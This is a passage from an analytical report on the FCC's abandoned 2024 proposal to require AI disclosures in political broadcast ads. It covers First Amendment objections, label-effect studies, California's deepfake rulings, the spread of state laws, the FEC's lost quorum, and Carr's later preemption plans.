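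The Institute's practical objection still holds because the FCC expected AI to help poorly funded candidates compete, and a rule that discouraged them from using it would reduce that benefit. The agency could have considered this drawback even if the Act did not require it to.

### Levels of scrutiny

Courts judge limits on speech by standards of differing strictness, and the FCC listed three that might apply:

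- "Heightened rational basis", for content-neutral rules on broadcasters, requires reasonable tailoring to a substantial government interest.
- Intermediate scrutiny, for content-based rules on broadcasters, requires an important interest unrelated to suppressing speech, and a rule that does not burden substantially more speech than necessary.
- Strict scrutiny requires a compelling interest and the least restrictive means of serving it.

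The FCC tentatively concluded that its rule would pass any First Amendment test. It claimed a compelling interest in transparency about AI in political ads, and argued that asking advertisers whether they had used AI and adding a one-sentence disclosure would not stop anyone from speaking.

FIRE replied that the lowest standard did not apply. The FCC had taken it from a case about barring former pirate broadcasters from low-power radio licences, a ban based on their past conduct rather than on what anyone said on air. FIRE and the broadcasters also argued that the AI rule was content-based because it singled out political ads. Under *Reed v. Town of Gilbert* (2015), a rule that applies to speech because of its topic is content-based and ordinarily faces strict scrutiny.

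The First Amendment would apply to the announcement even though the announcement would be true. FIRE relied on *Riley v. National Federation of the Blind* (1988), in which the Supreme Court struck down a requirement that professional fundraisers tell potential donors how much of the money they raised went to charity. The Court saw no constitutional difference between compelling a statement of fact and compelling an opinion. Governments have more freedom to require factual statements in commercial advertising, but political ads are not commercial speech.

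The FCC's best precedent was *Citizens United v. FEC* (2010). The Institute quoted its warning against laws that force speakers to hire campaign finance lawyers, but eight of the nine justices also upheld disclaimers on Citizens United's ads for its film about Hillary Clinton. Two of those ads lasted only ten seconds, so it is difficult to argue that lost airtime alone makes a disclaimer unconstitutional. The Court applied "exacting scrutiny", which requires a disclosure rule to be substantially related to a sufficiently important interest. In 2021 the Court added that such rules must be narrowly tailored.

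The broadcasters argued that only the interest in preventing corruption can justify restricting political speech. That goes too far for disclaimers, which *Citizens United* upheld as a way of informing voters. However, the disclaimers in that case identified the speaker. An AI announcement concerns how the ad was made, and it is less obvious why voters need to know that if the ad is not deceptive.

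FIRE also cited *Washington Post v. McManus* (2019), in which a federal appeals court ruled against a Maryland law requiring online platforms to publish and keep information about political ads. The judges objected that the law burdened platforms rather than the people buying the ads, and the FCC's proposed rule would likewise have placed its duties on the carrier. But the judges distinguished online platforms from broadcasters, which the Supreme Court has given weaker First Amendment protection because frequencies are scarce. FIRE and the broadcasters consider that reasoning obsolete, but the Supreme Court has not overruled it. The scarcity argument would do little to help the FCC answer objections based on candidates' own rights, and it does not apply to cable operators.

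### What labels do to viewers' opinions

Opponents argued that viewers would treat the announcement as a warning. If they were right, an honest advertiser would have to damage its own message. The FCC offered no evidence about how viewers would react, but researchers have since tested similar labels.

Scott Babwah Brennen and colleagues at New York University's Center on Technology Policy showed more than 1,000 people online ads for two fictional candidates in county commission races. Some ads carried Michigan's label (the video "has been manipulated by technical means"), some carried Florida's ("created in whole or in part with the use of generative artificial intelligence"), and others had no label. The researchers also varied the candidates' parties.

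Brennen explained in Marketplace's *AI labels on digital political ads might backfire on candidates, research shows* (2024) that labels lowered viewers' opinions of candidates from their own party or with no stated party, but not necessarily of candidates from the other party, whom they already rated poorly. In the attack ad, the label lowered opinions of the attacker but not of the target. The effects were small, partly because many people did not notice the labels.

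The American Association of Political Consultants' foundation found a sharper reaction. It made two versions of an ad for a fictional mayoral candidate, one with an AI-generated voice and facial expressions and one without AI. Different viewers saw each version with or without the label "This ad has been manipulated or generated by artificial intelligence", and recorded their reactions as they watched. According to Campaigns & Elections' *AI Disclaimers on Campaign Ads Are Sowing Mistrust, Study Finds*, approval fell sharply when the label appeared, and the label increased mistrust even of the ad made without AI. Larger type reduced trust, and many viewers missed the smaller type. The association had opposed the FCC's rule, and the label tested used the word "manipulated", which is more damning than anything in the FCC's wording.

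Labels seem to have less effect on whether people accept an argument. In *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026) showed 1,601 Americans messages about public policies. They labeled some messages as written by AI and some as written by a human, and left others unlabeled. Nearly 95% of those who saw a label believed it, but the labels did not significantly change how persuasive the messages were. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) describes an experiment with 3,861 participants in which a label made a news article about policy seem less accurate but had limited wider effects.

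None of these experiments tested the FCC's wording on broadcast television or radio. Florida's label is the closest match, and the New York University results suggest a small penalty for candidates, which supports the claim that the announcement would not be neutral in practice. The FCC would also have some difficulty showing a benefit, because a label that many viewers miss does little to inform them, and a more prominent one may make them distrust honest ads. However, Brennen's participants were least supportive of labelling only deceptive uses of AI, the narrower approach that many of the FCC's critics preferred.

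### How courts have treated AI labels

Courts have said little about AI labels in election ads. *Measuring Generative AI Content in Political Campaigns* (2026) notes a lack of litigation over which uses of AI state disclosure laws cover. The closest ruling concerns a California law, AB 2839, which banned materially deceptive election content but exempted labeled satire and parody.

Judge John Mendez, a federal trial judge in Sacramento, blocked most of the law in October 2024. The label it required had to be as large as the largest text in the video, as the Los Angeles Times' *Judge blocks California law that targeted deepfake campaign ads* (2024) reported, and had to stay on screen throughout. Mendez found that this would make the plaintiff's parody videos "almost unviewable", according to Mealey's *Judge Grants Injunction*. But he thought a spoken label, though possibly compelled speech,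 would not necessarily be unduly burdensome, the journalist Ashley Belanger reported.

In August 2025 Mendez struck the law down, ruling that it discriminated "based on content, viewpoint, and speaker", as quoted in the Daily Journal's *Judge strikes down California deepfake law as unconstitutional* (2025). The decision does not bind other courts. California had also prohibited unlabelled content and let its recipients sue, neither of which the FCC proposed. The FCC's on-screen text would have been much smaller than California's and appeared for only four seconds.

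The FCC's draft would probably still have failed. Under strict scrutiny, a court could point to a less restrictive rule covering only realistic fakes of real people or events. Even under intermediate or exacting scrutiny, the agency would have had to explain why it wanted to require the same announcement for a deepfake and a harmless AI-generated background, when it had almost no evidence of deepfakes on broadcast stations.

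Narrowing the rule to deceptive ads would have fit its purpose better, but someone would have had to decide which ads were misleading. The FCC had based the rule on technology to avoid that decision. California's law made deception the test, and Mendez held that it discriminated against protected speech.

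## How the proposal ended without a rule

The FCC never adopted a final rule, so it never had to defend its draft in court. It ran out of time before the November 2024 election, and eleven weeks later Brendan Carr, who had voted against the proposal, became chairman.

### The race against the election

Rosenworcel had hoped to move quickly. In July 2024 her spokesman told the Associated Press, in the story ABC News carried, that she would follow the regulatory process but believed "the time to act is now". The FCC first set deadlines of 4 September for comments and 19 September for replies. The National Association of Broadcasters and the Motion Picture Association, which represents the film studios, asked for more time because the proposal raised "significant, novel factual and legal issues". The FCC gave them a shorter extension than they wanted, moving the deadlines to 19 September and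 11 October, according to Radio World's *FCC Extends Time to Comment on Political AI Disclosure*. The Institute filed its letter on 19 September.

A rule was already very unlikely to be in force by election day, 5 November, and the extension made it almost impossible. A federal rule ordinarily cannot take effect until 30 days after publication, though an agency can shorten the wait for good cause. With the full 30-day wait, the rule had to appear in the Federal Register by 6 October. The original timetable left the FCC 17 days after the last replies to read the comments, write a final rule, vote on it and publish it. Under the extended timetable, the last replies were due five days after the 6 October cut-off.

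The FCC had already lost more time through its own delays, taking 75 days to get from Rosenworcel's draft in May to publication in August. Carr accepted a share of the blame on 7 October, at the Federalist Society debate with Bradley Smith and Chris Lewis. Broadband Breakfast's *AI in Political Ads Rule Unlikely Before Election* (2024) reported that he saw no path to a rule before the election, given how long the agency had taken to vote on the proposal and how long he had taken to cast his own vote. Rosenworcel's office replied that the FCC still planned to move forward, but gave no date.

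Republicans in Congress tried to block the proposal. Senators introduced the Ending FCC Meddling in Our Elections Act on 30 July, and Representative Andrew Clyde of Georgia introduced a House bill of the same name, H.R. 9913, on 4 October with four co-sponsors. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Ending FCC Meddling in Our Elections Act* (2024) would have stopped the FCC from finalising the proposal or adopting any "substantially similar" rule. The Senate Commerce Committee rejected a separate attempt to block the FCC, PYMNTS reported, although its Democratic chair, Senator Maria Cantwell, agreed that the agency could not finish before the election. Neither bill passed, and both lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2025.

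Donald Trump won the presidency on 5 November. Rosenworcel stayed on as chairwoman until 20 January 2025, so the Democrats who had carried the 3–2 vote in July could still have adopted a rule, but they did not. In *Media Rule Updates On Tap For Rosenworcel's Curtain Call*, RBR expected the December meeting to be the last under Rosenworcel. The main broadcasting item at that meeting was a proposal to tidy up the rules on station applications.

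A rule adopted in those weeks would probably not have lasted. Under the Congressional Review Act, a new Congress can vote by simple majorities, with the president's signature, to cancel rules that agencies issued late in the previous Congress, and Republicans were about to control both chambers. Cancellation also bars an agency from issuing substantially the same rule again without new legislation, so if Rosenworcel had pressed on, opponents could have won the permanent ban they had failed to get through Clyde's bill.

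### Whether the FCC formally withdrew the proposal

The FCC abandoned the proposal in practice, but there is no sign that it did so formally. It could have issued a report and order, the document in which it adopts rules or announces that it will not change them, or terminated Docket 24-211, where it collected the comments. Neither step appears in the agency's main lists of closed and pending business.

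In May 2025, the FCC's *Consumer and Governmental Affairs Bureau Seeks Comment on Termination of Certain Proceedings* listed 2,057 dockets that the agency might close as dormant. On 3 December the agency closed 2,048 of them, the largest such closure in its history, according to Radio Ink's *FCC Ends 2,000 Dormant Dockets, Keeps Radio Reforms in Play*. The AI docket was not on the May list. Nearly all the listed dockets dated from 2023 or earlier, while the last replies on AI ads had been due only seven months before the list came out, so the omission doesn't show that Carr wanted to keep the AI docket alive.

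The agency's plans for future rules are stronger evidence. The FCC's *Unified Agenda of Federal Regulatory and Deregulatory Actions* (August 2026) lists the December 2024 cleanup proposal and a 2023 proceeding on AI in robocalls, but nothing on AI in political ads. The omission is not conclusive, because the printed agenda covers only rules likely to have a significant economic effect on many small businesses or other small entities.

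The FCC most likely simply stopped working on the proposal. The draft is not binding, but a future majority could return to it. It would probably have to ask for new comments first, because the technology and the state laws have changed so much.

### Why it failed

The change of leadership explains better than timing why the FCC dropped the idea after the 2024 election. The chairman largely controls what the commissioners vote on, and Carr believed that the FCC had no business adopting this rule. Timing explains why no rule was in place for the election, but the draft was not limited to one election, and in October Rosenworcel's office was still promising to continue.

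The effect of the legal objections is harder to judge. No court considered them, and the FCC never answered them, because an agency normally responds to comments when it issues a final rule, and the FCC never issued one. The objections were part of Carr's case against the proposal, and they may have made Democrats less willing to rush a rule through after the election. If Kamala Harris had won, they would probably have decided whether the rule survived in court.

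There is no evidence that the Institute's letter influenced the outcome. Carr published his dissent in July, the same month as the Senate bill and about two months before the Institute wrote. Communications Daily's *Carr and Former FEC Chair Question FCC Authority on AI Political Ads* describes Carr and Smith making much the same case at the October debate, but Carr had held that view from the start. There is stronger evidence that the broadcasters and film studios affected events, since the FCC changed its timetable at their request.

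### State laws in place of a federal rule

The states have since done most of the regulating. By June 2026, more than 30 had laws that apply to AI-generated material in political ads, while federal law did not yet regulate such ads, according to *AI Restrictions in Political Ads* (2026), a guide from the law firm Wiley. *As states ban political deepfakes, Mass. lawmakers lag behind* (Curi and Deehan, 2026) put the figure at 29 in August. The totals may differ because Wiley includes general laws on the use of a person's voice or likeness.

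The guide divides the laws into three kinds:

- Disclaimer laws, the most common kind, require a label on ads that contain deepfakes. New Mexico and Mississippi have such laws, and Colorado and Washington also require a label in the file's metadata.
- Prohibitions, as in Maryland and Texas, forbid realistic AI impersonations meant to deceive voters.
- Likeness laws, as in Montana and Virginia, let people sue over AI depictions that they did not permit. Some states exempt political campaigns from these.

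In most states, a candidate shown in a deepfake can sue whoever paid for the ad. California lets anyone sue to have a deepfake taken down, while in Maryland only the state can enforce the law. Penalties range from small fines to prison. Most states allow satire and parody. Courts have struck down deepfake laws in California and Hawaii under the First Amendment.

These laws generally cover only realistic imitations of people, which is narrower than the FCC's definition. But they can cover online ads, which the FCC could not. Broadcast Law Blog's *AI in Political Attack Ads* describes a 2026 YouTube ad in which a convincing AI copy of Democratic Senate candidate James Talarico read out old tweets, apparently his own, and added approving remarks such as "so true". A small label in one corner identified the ad as AI-generated.

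Broadcasters now face something close to what the FCC had wanted to avoid. It had proposed one duty for every station, but stations now have to follow wording and liability rules that differ from state to state. Broadcast Law Blog notes that in a few states, the criminal and civil statutes differ on what an ad must disclose.

Goldin (2026), in *AI ads are popular in the 2026 midterms*, reported in September 2026 that the state laws had not ended undisclosed use either. The FCC's rule might not have done better, because a station could have relied on the buyer's word and the draft set no penalty for a buyer who lied.

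### An election agency without enough members

The Institute and Carr had both argued that the FCC was encroaching on the FEC's authority. For most of the time since, the FEC has been unable to use its main powers because it lost its quorum in spring 2025. It needs four commissioners to hold meetings, issue advisory opinions or approve enforcement actions. *FEC on the Cusp of Regaining Quorum as Senate Prepares to Vote* (Greenwood, 2026) reports that two Republicans had resigned and Trump had fired Ellen Weintraub, the Democrat who had written to Rosenworcel in support of the FCC's plan. A third Republican left five months later, and only two Democrats remained.

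By December 2026 the FEC had more than 300 enforcement cases pending, and roughly a third of them were close to the five-year limit for seeking civil penalties. The agency's 2024 interpretive rule on AI was still in place, but it could not punish anyone for fraudulent misrepresentation. In July 2026 a Republican and a Democrat in the House asked the FEC for help on AI, according to CBS News' *Weeks before Election Day, the nation's campaign finance regulator can't enforce the* (2026). The FEC had no power to adopt a rule in response.

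On 7 December 2026 the Senate was due to vote on two Republican nominees, Ashley Stow and Andrew Woodson, who would bring the FEC back to four members. The bipartisan safeguard that Smith had praised would still require all four to agree on any new rule.

### Carr's own plan for AI disclosure

As chairman, Carr said in September 2025 that the FCC was exploring whether it could override "heavy handed" state AI laws. Route Fifty's *FCC chair floats preempting state AI laws* (2025) reported that experts doubted the agency had the authority. The FCC raised the question that month in an inquiry about barriers to building communications networks.

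On 11 December Trump signed an executive order telling the FCC's chairman to begin a proceeding on a federal reporting and disclosure standard for AI models, which would override conflicting state laws. The next day Carr announced that the FCC would do so (Roy 2025, *FCC to Start Mulling Federal AI Standards, Carr Says*). Asked whether Congress or Trump and the agencies had the power to override state laws, Carr cited the order and said that the FCC was "open-minded on where that goes", according to FedScoop.

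Opponents had already attacked the September inquiry. State attorneys general told the FCC that their laws on matters such as AI scams and rent-setting were not "remotely related" to limiting telecommunications networks (Duane Morris, *23 State Attorneys General Urge FCC to Stand Down*). EPIC (2026) argued that Congress had not given the FCC jurisdiction to override state AI laws. In 2024, EPIC had asked the FCC to require more detailed announcements on political ads. These positions are consistent because imposing duties on licensed stations is a different power from overriding state laws.

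There is no sign that in 2026 the FCC opened the proceeding Carr had announced. Its printed agenda that August had no entry for an AI disclosure standard, though the agenda's limits apply here too.

Carr took a narrower view of the agency's power in 2024. In his dissent, quoted in TV Tech's *FCC's Carr Opposes Effort to Require Disclosure of AI-Content in Political Ads*, he wrote that the FCC, unlike Congress, could not adopt uniform rules and was "not the right entity to consider these issues". At the October debate, he cited *Loper Bright* and the Constitution to argue that Congress should decide whether to regulate political speech.

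The two positions do not flatly contradict each other. The later plan concerns AI models rather than political ads, so it would not directly affect campaign speech, and Carr has promised only to ask whether a standard is needed. But the FCC's authority is, if anything, harder to establish for the later plan, because the FCC licenses the stations that would have aired the 2024 announcement but not the companies that develop AI models.

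Carr has been more consistent on policy. In 2024 he called for light-touch regulation of AI, and overriding strict state laws would serve that aim. Granting a request from the Club for Growth, a conservative group, which the FCC put out for comment in October 2026, might also serve it. *FCC considers allowing more political robocalls before midterms* (Swenson, 2026) reported that the group wanted a waiver to let political groups make unsolicited robocalls to mobile phones with artificial or prerecorded voices. The FCC could have granted the waiver days before the midterm elections. In 2024 Carr had objected to new rules on AI in political speech "at the eleventh hour", although those rules would have added a burden and the waiver would remove one.

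The Institute's 2024 letter covers only political ads, so it is not a position on a standard for AI models. Its main argument would still pose a problem for Carr's plan. Smith and Lawkowski argued that the FCC cannot require disclosures about AI unless Congress specifically gives it that power, and an executive order cannot do so.
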